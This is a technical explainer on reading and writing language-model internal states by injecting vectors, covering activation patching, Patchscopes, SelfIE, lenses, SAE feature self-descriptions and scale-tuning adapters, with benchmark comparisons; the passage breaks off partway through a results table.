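# Injecting Vectors into Language Models to Read and Write Their Internal States

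## What it means to feed a vector into a language model

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but in between it computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can insert a vector into that computation and let the model continue from there. Researchers do this to read a model's internal states or to write to them. To read a state, they insert it into a new prompt and have the model describe in words what it means. To write, they insert a concept, a saved state or a learned instruction and watch how the model's behaviour changes. In both cases, no text would have produced the inserted numbers at that position, so it is far from obvious that the model's output should make sense.

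### From text to next-word probabilities

The models discussed here are transformers, which first split text into tokens, the words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). For each token, the model looks up one row in a table of numbers called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token embedding. The largest GPT-2, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist analyzed in *interpreting GPT* (2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 1,600 numbers each.

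The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this GPT-2. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_i^0$ as the token embedding. This vector is an activation, or hidden state. Each layer updates it in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give in slightly different symbols:

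$$m_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1})$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(m_i^{\ell})$$

The first step, attention, computes a weighted sum of information from several token positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The inputs stop at $i$, so a position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The second step, a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time.

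Both steps add their result to the existing vector. An activation at layer 20 is therefore the token embedding plus everything that twenty layers have added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has the same width at every layer (1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2), so an activation from any layer fits into any other layer, though it may not mean anything there.

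At the top, the model rescales the vector at the last position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{norm}(h_n^{L})\, W_U)$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Replacing a vector and adding to one

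An injection interrupts this computation at one or more token positions and at a chosen layer, the target layer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, a framework for reading activations, write replacement as

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The activation on the right comes from position $i$ and source layer $\ell$ of another run, possibly of a different model. It replaces the activation on the left, at position $i^*$ and target layer $\ell^*$ of the receiving model. The token at that position is only a placeholder, and researchers often choose one with little meaning of its own, such as "x" or "?". The function $f$ may leave the vector unchanged, or it may be an adapter, a small trained function that transforms the vector before it is inserted.

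Addition keeps the vector that is already there and shifts it:

$$h^{\ell^*} \leftarrow h^{\ell^*} + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scale, and the length of the shift is $\alpha$ times the length, or norm, of $v$. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) first rescales $v$ to length one, so $\alpha$ is the length of the shift. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does not rescale its vectors. In Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, those vectors have 5,376 numbers and an average norm of 4,664, so the preferred scale of 4 adds a vector about 18,700 long on average.

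Nothing in the model distinguishes an injected vector from the activations it computes itself. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer cut in two at some layer, with the lower half turning tokens into activations and the upper half turning activations into scores. The upper half multiplies an injected vector by the same weights as any other, and the result passes up the residual stream at that position. Through attention, the injected vector also affects later positions, including the tokens the model goes on to generate, but it doesn't affect earlier ones. Generating each token requires another run of the model, so *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), another method for reading activations, repeats the replacement on every run.

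Injecting a vector at the target layer leaves the placeholder's own activations in place at the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to them, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. Injecting at the input embeddings avoids this because there are no layers below them.

### Where the vectors come from

The most direct source of a vector is another run of a model. Lincroft and colleagues give a standard example, in which a model predicts "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". The second prompt is then run again, with one activation overwritten by the corresponding one from the first run. If the prediction changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two cities in that setting. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations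 with saved ones, and lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for it.

Patching isolates the effect of a vector less well than it seems to. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) derives that the measured effect of a patched component also includes interactions with the state of other components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. In the Colosseum experiment, the two prompts are nearly identical, which limits that distance. Patching an activation onto a "?" in an unrelated prompt doesn't limit the distance in this way, so the output depends on both the vector and the receiving prompt.

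Other vectors are the product of arithmetic on many activations. For a concept vector, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt "Tell me about {word}", records the activation just before the model's reply, and subtracts the average over other words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does nearly the same with 100 unrelated nouns as the baseline:

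$$v_c = h_c^{\ell} - \bar{h}_{\text{baseline}}^{\ell}$$

The subtraction removes what all the prompts share, such as the chat format and the fact that somebody has asked a question. This leaves a direction that points from words in general towards this word. The model was never in a state equal to this direction, which is a good reason to add it to an existing activation rather than replace one with it.

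A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts to start from. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions $d_k$, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and for any one activation nearly all the weights $a_k$ are zero. Each $d_k$ is an SAE feature. SAE features don't come with labels, unlike concept vectors, for which the researcher chose the word. Someone has to work out what each feature represents, which makes SAE features natural candidates for reading by injection.

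The remaining kind of vector is learned by gradient descent, the procedure of small error-reducing steps that also trains the model itself. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) place a short row of free vectors, called a soft prompt, before the token embeddings and adjust only those vectors until the frozen model performs a task well. Because these vectors are trained only for the task, they need not match any real tokens, whereas a copied activation is at least a real state of a model, though in an unusual place.

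### Reading, writing and the word "CEO"

Reading and writing use the same operation but differ in what the researcher already knows. Researchers read a vector when they don't know its content, and they choose a prompt that will make the output informative about it. They write with a vector when they know its content, or at least intend it, and want to change the output. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of writing with copied activations. Some models can name sushi's country of origin and Japan's largest city, but fail when one question combines the two. Copying an activation from the end of such a question back to an earlier token in the same prompt can correct the answer. Lindsey combines reading and writing by writing a concept into the model and then asking the model whether it notices an injected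 thought.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues illustrate reading an internal state with the word "CEO". They run a source prompt that contains the word and save the activation at "CEO" from a source layer. They then run a second prompt, made of repetitions like "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", up to the target layer. There they replace the vector at "?" with the saved one, which they may first transform, and run the remaining layers.

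Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) explain the purpose of the odd-looking prompt in a blog walkthrough also titled *Patchscopes*. If a word replaces the question mark, a model trained to predict the next word should repeat it, because everything before it follows that pattern. If an activation is put there instead, the model should output whatever word its upper layers extract from the vector. An activation from a very low source layer would yield little more than "CEO" itself, but one from a higher layer, where attention has mixed in the rest of the sentence, could yield the person or the company that the sentence is about. The walkthrough's example uses the pronoun in "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…". When the activation at "It" is taken after four layers, the model outputs "Patchscopes". The receiving prompt does not contain that word, so it must have come from the vector.

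The inference is weaker when the output contains a fact that the source text never mentioned, because the layers after the injection also store knowledge and can supply the fact. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the rest of the computation can decode the information from the vector, not that the vector stored all of it.

### Why should an early layer make sense of a vector from layer 20?

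Suppose we take the activation at "CEO" from layer 20 and feed it into the first layer. That layer was trained on token embeddings, of which the largest GPT-2 has 50,257. The layer-20 activation mixes a token with its context and the beginnings of a prediction about the next word, so it is not one of those embeddings. Researchers working with concept vectors often avoid this mismatch by putting the vector back at the layer where they computed it. Methods that read activations don't always do this. Chen and colleagues insert activations from many different layers at layer 3. Hussein and colleagues took the activation at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from every layer of a 40-layer model and fed each one into the first layer. They used the resulting descriptions to judge at which layer the model had identified the right person.

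The usual explanation for why activations can make sense at other layers starts from the additions in the layer equations. A transformer could in principle rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute the same function, but each activation would then make sense only at the layer it came from. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist argues that two things discourage this. Every layer computes $x + f(x)$, which makes it easy to leave the vector unchanged, so the coordinates tend to carry over. The standard penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Chen and colleagues similarly hypothesise, for injection, that the additive structure leads to a unified representation across layers.

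The evidence for shared coordinates comes largely from the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the same post. It skips the remaining layers and applies the final step to an activation from the middle of the model:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{norm}(h^{\ell})\, W_U)$$

On GPT-2, the logit lens gives sensible results well before the final layer. After the phrase "model with 175", the top guess at an intermediate layer is "million", a reasonable guess that later layers revise. Belrose and colleagues found nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, and in BLOOM and OPT 125M the lens often just returned the input token for more than half the layers. They attribute this to representational drift, meaning that the model encodes the same information differently at different depths. Their tuned lens corrects for the drift by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for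 each layer and applying the logit lens to $A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell$. Nearby layers encode information similarly, so a translation learned for one layer usually works on its neighbours with a modest loss, which grows as the activations of the two layers become less alike. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) instead corrects for the drift by averaging how small changes at a layer affect the final layer, and still finds mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

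These lenses all carry an activation forward to the end of the model, whereas injection at an early layer carries it backward, and the GPT-2 results are less encouraging for that direction. In nostalgebraist's first measurement, the vectors already resembled the final output more than the input after a single layer. A second measurement, taken relative to the input, showed a much smaller jump, and some tokens, such as a rare "plasma", remained quite visible for many layers. Elhage and colleagues add that token embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, leaving the rest for the layers to use. Much of what a layer-20 activation contains may therefore lie in directions that were rare in the first layers' inputs during training.

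That doesn't necessarily stop the model from using the vector, and it suggests a second explanation. Since layers add to the stream and what they add persists, the early layers may not need to make good use of the vector. Its content could pass through them, with some irrelevant additions, to the depth where the model normally handles content of that kind. How much of the content reaches that depth would then depend on the model, the size of the vector and both layers.

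### How the pieces came together

These techniques existed before researchers combined them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traces patching to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the causal paths that produce it, which Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020. The logit lens appeared the same year, and soft prompts in 2021. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used patching, under the name causal tracing, to locate where a model recalls facts. All of this work either measured how an output changed or read single tokens. In 2023 Pal and colleagues moved activations into a separate prompt to recover several upcoming tokens at once, and in 2024 *Patchscopes* and *SelfIE* used such prompts to get open-ended descriptions from models without extra training.

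## Asking an untrained model to describe a vector

Patchscopes and SelfIE need no trained reader because they rely on things language models already do well, such as repeating, completing or summarising text. In both, as in the "CEO" example, the researcher inserts a saved activation at a placeholder in a second prompt and takes the model's continuation as a description of it. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the quality of the description depends on the prompt and on where the activation is inserted.

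### Five choices, with the older lenses as special cases

A source text, a token position, a source model and a source layer pick out the activation to read. Ghandeharioun and colleagues define a Patchscope by the five choices that remain:

$$(T,\; i^*,\; f,\; \mathcal{M}^*,\; \ell^*)$$

Here $T$ is the target prompt, $i^*$ the position of the placeholder, $f$ the function that transforms the vector before insertion, $\mathcal{M}^*$ the receiving model and $\ell^*$ the target layer. In the "CEO" example, $T$ is the row of repeated words, $i^*$ is the position of "?", and the receiving model can be the source model. If the vector goes in unchanged, $f$ is the identity function, $f(h) = h$.

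The logit lens is a Patchscope in which the source and target models are the same, $f$ is the identity function, and the target layer is the last layer. No layers remain above the insertion, so attention can't bring in other tokens and the target prompt $T$ can be anything. The tuned lens has the same settings except that $f$ is its learned correction, $f(h) = A_\ell h + b_\ell$. Causal tracing is also a Patchscope, with a noisy copy of the source text as the target prompt. The closest predecessor to Patchscopes is the Future Lens of Pal and colleagues, which already used unrelated target prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". Probes, classifiers trained to predict a label from an activation, are not Patchscopes because they don't use a receiving model.

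This notation is useful because it reveals combinations nobody had tried, though Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't present it as a contribution in itself. Both lenses skip the layers between the source layer and the output, and most patching experiments had reused the source text as the target prompt. If the vector is instead inserted into a new prompt with many layers still to run, the model can use those layers to answer a question about it.

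### Repeating a token

The row of repetitions is called a token identity prompt. It has the form "tok1→tok1; tok2→tok2; …; tokk", where each "tok" is a random token, and it suits questions with a one-token answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it to test how early in its layers a model determines the next token. They took 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and saved the activation at the last token of each passage. They then inserted each activation into the token identity prompt at the layer it came from, and checked whether the model's top token matched the one it predicts after the full passage. They tested LLaMA2 (13 billion weights), Vicuna (13 billion), GPT-J (6 billion) and Pythia (12 billion).

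From layer 10 upwards, this method matched the final prediction more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens on all four models, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. The Patchscope required no training, whereas the tuned lens learned its matrices from 10,000 other passages. Below layer 10, every method did badly, with the tuned lens slightly ahead.

Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because an activation from layer 18 passes through all the layers above it, which the lenses skip. A control on LLaMA2 suggests that the repetitions also matter. Its prompt, a single token preceded by padding, sent the vector through the same layers without any examples of repetition and was less effective overall. The choice of tokens made little difference, with stable results across five random sets, particularly in the upper layers.

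### Completing a sentence about an attribute

To find out whether an activation contains a particular fact, a researcher can write a phrase that names the attribute and ends in the placeholder, such as "The largest city in x". The researcher then replaces "x" with the vector from the last token of a subject, such as "States" in a sentence about the United States. The reading succeeds if the model continues with "New York City". This kind of prompt is useful when the question is specific and the answer is easy to check, and it doesn't require a list of possible answers.

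Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared this prompt with probes on GPT-J, using facts such as a company's CEO or the colour of a fruit. They kept only the facts that GPT-J completed correctly when asked in ordinary words, which left 12 tasks with enough data and 1,453 examples in total. They trained a logistic regression probe for each layer to predict the answer from the activation. The table gives accuracy on seven of the tasks, averaged over source layers.

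| Task | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

Across all 12 tasks, the Patchscope was significantly better on six and significantly worse only on the category of an object.

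### How fair was the comparison with probes?

The model was allowed more guesses than the probe. For each activation, the researchers tried every target layer, let the model generate up to 20 tokens each time, and counted the example as correct if any output contained the answer. A footnote by Hussein and colleagues confirms this scoring rule. The probe's only guess was the label it gave the highest probability.

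Extra guesses help even when the vector contributes nothing. Suppose that each output has a 1% chance of containing the right answer by luck, and that a model with 32 layers gets one independent try per layer:

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275$$

The score from luck alone would be over a quarter. In practice, outputs from neighbouring target layers are probably similar, which would reduce the inflation.

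Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, running six of the same tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. When an answer from any target layer counted, Patchscopes scored between 21% and 73%, depending on the task. With layer 15 as the only source and the first layer as the only target, it scored between 6% and 16%. This pair of layers may be a poor choice, so the drop can't be attributed to having fewer guesses alone.

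In a cleaner test, they fine-tuned a Llama model on biographies of invented people whose favourite foods, sports and board games had been shuffled at random. They then used Patchscopes to read the fine-tuned model's activations with an ordinary Llama that had never seen the biographies. Patchscopes named the right sport for 24% of the people and the right board game for 27%. For comparison, they prompted a Llama model with text alone, as many times as Patchscopes had target layers, again counting a person as correct if any of the answers was right. This scored 19% on both sports and board games. Both approaches scored zero on favourite foods. There are few common sports and board games, so guessing could explain most of Patchscopes' apparent success on those two questions.

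The probe could also name only answers that occurred in its training data, and six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing together. Most companies have different CEOs, so its training data would rarely have included the right name, which probably explains its score of 5.0% on that task. The probe scored zero on seven further tasks, including capitals and largest cities, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues left those tasks out of the main comparison. It did about as well as the Patchscope where many examples share a few labels, as with an athlete's position. The Patchscope did clearly better on the phase of a substance, which also has few labels, but it got a try at every target layer, which makes a high score easy when there are so few possible answers.

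An open vocabulary is an advantage in practice because nobody has to list the world's CEOs beforehand. The gap between 47.8% and 5.0% mostly reflects that advantage and the scoring rule, so it is poor evidence that the activation contains information a well-trained probe would miss.

### What the vector needs to contain

An activation can pass the attribute test without containing the answer. The researchers kept only facts that GPT-J had already shown it could recall, so if the vector merely identifies the United States, the layers after the injection can supply New York. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' caution about later computation applies to this kind of case. The separate prompt guarantees only that no further information from the source text can enter, so unless the model guesses, whatever identifies the subject has to arrive through the vector.

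The tasks also require no information beyond the subject's identity. When Li and colleagues gave the same Llama model the source text and the question in ordinary words, it averaged 64% over the six tasks, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. The Patchscopes average also varied with how they ran the jobs, rising to 49% when they ran them one after another instead of in parallel on separate GPUs.

The wording of the prompt also affects the output. In one example, Li and colleagues took an activation from the phrase "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and inserted it into several prompts about money. The model wrote about the dirham of the United Arab Emirates when given "The official currency of x", the peso when given "The monetary unit of x", and the Dominican Republic when given "What is the official currency? x". None of these outputs mentioned New Zealand, but all were fluent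 and about currencies because the prompts were. A narrow prompt makes a plausible answer likely even when the vector contributes little.

Gong and colleagues (2026) found that common word associations can also override the contextual information in an inserted activation, according to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). They counteract this bias by adjusting the scores of the candidate tokens.

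### Describing an entity

When a researcher knows that a vector stands for a person, place or thing, but not which attribute to look for, a few short example descriptions work better than a direct question. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used "Syria: Country in the Middle East", "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and a similar entry for Samsung, followed by "x". The model continues the pattern by describing the vector injected at "x".

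They applied this prompt to the activation at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales", using Vicuna 13B and inserting each activation at the layer it came from. Over the first six layers the description changed as follows:

| Layer | What the model wrote | Part of the name it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
| 4 | a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort | Princess of Wales |
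| 5 | a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales | Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles, famous for her beauty and humanitarian work | Diana, Princess of Wales |

When Pythia 12B processed "Alexander the Great", its descriptions passed through Great Britain and the Wall Street crash of 1929 before reaching the Macedonian king at layer 5. The natural interpretation is that attention brings in the words of a name from right to left, so that the last token gradually comes to represent the whole name. A logit lens would hardly show this, because it reads out a guess at the next word. A probe would need the intermediate answers as labels in advance, and few people would have thought to include them.

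The last step in the Diana example is less certain than the earlier ones. The model might name Diana even if the vector contained only "Princess of Wales", because she is probably the best-known holder of the title. The details about her marriage and charity work could come from the receiving model's own knowledge. An equally specific example about a less famous person would better test whether the vector itself contains this information.

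To test whether the pattern was general, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from a question-answering dataset and compared the model's descriptions with those on Wikipedia. The overlap in wording grew over the first five layers and then slowly declined. The least popular subjects scored much lower than the most popular ones, as expected if the receiving model has to supply part of the description.

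The decline probably comes from what the researchers call placeholder contamination. They inserted each activation at the layer it came from, so inserting at a later layer left more of the placeholder's original vectors in place in the layers below. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna first described a type of pasta, apparently completing the fragment "ton" as "Rigatoni". It then described the hotel chain and, at layers 5 and 6, the socialite. From layer 7 onwards, it described the letter "x" as a "placeholder for a variable or concept".

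The choice of placeholder therefore matters, because a symbol with its own meaning can end up in the description. Hussein and colleagues recommend putting the placeholder late in the prompt. If it comes last, no other prompt tokens can pick up its original meaning, although generated tokens still can. In 2024, the researchers had no general rules for writing prompts and expected complicated questions to need trial and error over many configurations.

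### Summarising a message that contains no words

The prompts so far assume that the researcher knows what kind of thing the vector represents. SelfIE, by Chen and colleagues, makes fewer assumptions. A chat model can summarise any message a user sends it, so SelfIE replaces the message with a vector. The user's turn is five placeholder tokens, and the model's reply already begins with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". SelfIE inserts the same activation at all five placeholders at layer 3, and the model completes the reply.

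This wording suits exploratory reading, where the content could be anything. For a physics question about syrup, the descriptions from early layers mentioned its glittery look, and those from later layers mentioned its thickness and eventually viscosity. When Llama-2-70B-Chat answered "Yes" to a trolley problem that required a one-word answer, the descriptions suggested that it was conforming to majority opinion. These are single examples with no known correct description, so a reader can't tell whether the model reasoned that way or only described the vector in a way that sounds like reasoning.

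Chen and colleagues ran a test with known answers using TextWorld, a program that generates small text-based games. Each example described a series of actions and objects, such as a bedroom with a closed wooden door. They took the activation at the last mention of an object, inserted it into a prompt and told the model to choose between two states, such as "open" and "closed", presented in random order. They had balanced the data so that a probe could not predict the answer from either the object's name or the description alone. Accuracy well above one half should therefore mean that the model got information about the state from the vector.

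Across 3,400 examples, SelfIE chose the right state 60–80% of the time, and more often for activations from later layers. This was about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples. Both methods chose between the same two answers, so the comparison is fairer than the one with attributes. Chen and colleagues describe the result as recovering 60–80% of the information about an object's state, but random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. For a narrow question like this one, reading by injection offers little gain in accuracy to someone who can label a hundred examples.

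The test also depended on the receiving model's ability to follow instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 gave an answer other than the two options 27% of the time, compared with 18% for the 13-billion version and 4% for the 70-billion version. Among the remaining answers, the smaller models were about as accurate as the largest. An untrained model may therefore score low because it failed to understand the task, even though the vector contains the information.

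### Which words depend on the vector?

A model that has written "Mount Everest" will readily add that it is a popular tourist attraction, whether or not the vector contained anything about tourism. Chen and colleagues address this with a relevancy score for each generated token:

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens generated so far and $h$ is the injected activation. The first term is the probability of token $t_i$ with the activation in place. The second is its probability given the same prompt and preceding tokens, but with the placeholder's ordinary vector.

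In the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", to use made-up probabilities, the model might give "Everest" a probability of 0.90 after "Mount" with the activation and 0.30 without it, so the score is 0.60. The preceding words make "attraction" likely even without the activation, so its probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.93, which gives a score of 0.02. Chen and colleagues display the score as highlighting, with darker words depending more on the injected activation.

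The score measures whether the vector influenced a word, which is necessary for a faithful description but not sufficient. An activation about K2 could raise the probability of "Everest", and the wrong mountain would then appear in dark highlighting. A word can also score low when the vector does encode the relevant information, if the preceding words already make it predictable. For example, "attraction" would score low after "popular tourist" even if the activation encoded tourism.

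### From untrained to trained readers

These experiments all used models that were current in 2024 or older, and GPT-J dates from 2021. Since then, most research has moved to training the model that describes the vector. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists the main approaches. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a model to answer questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders learn to describe an activation well enough for a second model to rebuild it from the text.

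*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) compared several of these methods with the untrained ones on 1,560 short texts. Each method received the activation at the last token of a text and answered one question about the text's gist and one about a detail. Another model graded the answers, and the table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
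|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation Oracles | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |

Zhao and colleagues changed the untrained methods, replacing both the few-shot examples and the request for a summary with a direct question. They also fixed the target layer near the bottom of the model, so Patchscopes no longer produced a guess for every layer. The trained methods had the further advantage of training on more than 300,000 questions about the same kinds of text. A better prompt might narrow the gap, but on Llama even SelfIE's score would have to more than triple to match that of the weaker trained method. The task is also harder than identifying a named subject, because a single vector has to convey what a passage of up to 64 tokens was about.

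Later work still uses parts of the 2024 work. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) keeps the Patchscopes notation and trains only the function $f$, which the single-model experiments had mostly left as the identity. The Activation Difference Lens combines Patchscopes with the logit lens and other tools to describe how fine-tuning has changed a model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses SelfIE as an untrained baseline. The vectors there are features, and the prompt treats each one as an unknown word: "What is the meaning of the word 'v'?"

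## Setting the size and offset of the injected vector

A saved activation has a length that the model produced, but an SAE feature provides only a direction, so whoever injects it has to choose a length. This choice can determine whether the model describes the feature correctly or makes something up.

Length matters because the function $f$ in each layer step, $x + f(x)$, includes its own normalisation, as *The Temporal Residual* (2026) spells out. The output of $f$ therefore depends mostly on the direction of $x$ and is about as large for a short vector as for a long one. Suppose that $f(x)$ has length 10 and is perpendicular to $x$. If $x$ has length 2, the cosine similarity between $x$ and the sum is

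$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.20$$

where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A single step has almost buried the injected vector. If $x$ has length 100, the similarity is 0.995, and the step has hardly changed it. A very long vector can therefore survive many layers while drowning out the results of any processing along the way.

A vector can also have the wrong offset. A concept vector lacks the component that ordinary activations share, so if a layer's inputs normally have a non-zero average, the layer may process the vector incorrectly even if its direction is right.

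### Fluent descriptions at every scale

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2B, a small Google model, describe its own SAE features. Their prompt asked for the meaning of the word "X", and they replaced the vector at "X" with the feature's direction multiplied by a scale, which set the vector's length. At low scales, the model gave contradictory descriptions of the same feature. At high scales, it gave definitions that would fit almost any word. The best scale varied between features, so they had to find it separately for each one.

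*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, gives an example from a Llama model, using a feature that responds to code for handling events such as mouse clicks. The untrained model described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth at scale 1, a device that detects and reports an event at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. All three descriptions are fluent, but only the second is close to correct. Pepper and colleagues score a description by having the model write short conversations that fit it, then counting how often the feature becomes active on them. The hit rates were 0%, 17% and 3%, respectively.

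### Choosing a scale without knowing the answer

Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for signs of a good scale that don't require knowing what the feature means. If the model has picked up the injected direction $d$, they reasoned, some trace of it should reach the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. Their self-similarity measure is the cosine similarity between $d$ and the activation at that token after layer 16:

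$$S(\alpha) = \cos\left(h_{\text{last}}^{16}(\alpha),\, d\right)$$

Self-similarity keeps rising beyond the best scale, even as the descriptions become generic, so its maximum is a poor guide to which scale to use. It is more useful for identifying features the model can't describe, because a feature whose self-similarity stays low at every scale is usually one of them. There were exceptions in both directions, including a feature for "Sara" and "trace" that had high self-similarity but still got wrong descriptions.

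The second measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its answer:

$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_t p_\alpha(t) \log p_\alpha(t)$$

Entropy is low when the model is confident about its first word, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the vector. Entropy often had a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, frequently where the description was best, and rose as descriptions lost their meaning. However, the lowest value overall usually came at a smaller scale, and sometimes at zero, where there is no feature to describe.

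The researchers therefore normalised both measures and took a weighted difference, so that high self-similarity and low entropy both raise a scale's score. The best scale ranked in the top three much more often by this combined score than by either measure alone.

### Checking 100 features by hand

For a larger test, they used half of the SAE features from layer 6 of Gemma 2B, dropped those with low self-similarity, and generated 32 descriptions of each at scales from 0 to 200. They then used Llama 70B to check whether the descriptions agreed with existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. GPT-3.5 had generated those labels from passages on which each feature was most active. Agreement was about 51% using all 32 descriptions and 54% using the composite's top three.

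The researchers then drew 100 features at random from the disagreements and graded both explanations themselves, once forgivingly and once strictly.

| Verdict | Forgiving | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the injection-based description correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the Neuronpedia label correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both correct, but the good description outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
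| Both incorrect | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

The two standards differ over cases like a feature that is most active on the word "compile". The injection-based description conveyed the word's general meaning without naming it, which counted as correct under the forgiving standard. Injection led by 24 features under that standard and trailed by one under the strict standard, so the result depends on whether a near-synonym counts as correct. In about a third of cases, both explanations were correct and Llama 70B had wrongly marked them as disagreeing. Because the sample contains only cases marked as disagreements, it can't be used to estimate either method's accuracy. The labels were also a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 was given only a few passages per feature.

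Some failures came from the question in the prompt rather than the scale. One feature is active on words that start with "Char", but the model described it as a gift, apparently through the word "charity". A prompt that asked the model to repeat "X" four times worked better for features like this, which represent spelling more than meaning.

### Learning the scale and the offset

Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter instead of searching for a scale, and kept the receiving model frozen. The adapter's output replaces the placeholder's token embedding in a prompt that asks what the placeholder means. They trained it on vectors with known descriptions. Some were SAE features with labels that another model had written, and others were concept vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, each with about 17 descriptions. They first rescaled every vector to length one.

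They compared these forms of adapter:

- $f(h) = \alpha h$, which only changes the length
- $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, which also adds the same learned vector $b$, called the bias, to every input
- $f(h) = \alpha h + UV^\top h + b$, where $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices with $r$ columns, so the extra term can treat up to $r$ directions differently from the rest
- $f(h) = UV^\top h + b$, which drops the scaled copy of the input
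- $f(h) = Wh + b$, where the full matrix $W$ can transform every direction separately

The table shows results for features from SAEs trained on layer 19 of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers injected the feature vectors into the instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose own vectors also have 4,096 numbers. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in labels held out of the adapter's training. The last column gives $e^{-\text{loss}}$, a typical probability per token.

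| Adapter | Trained numbers | Loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ (no change) | 0 | 4.834 | 0.8% |
| $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.543 | 1.1% |
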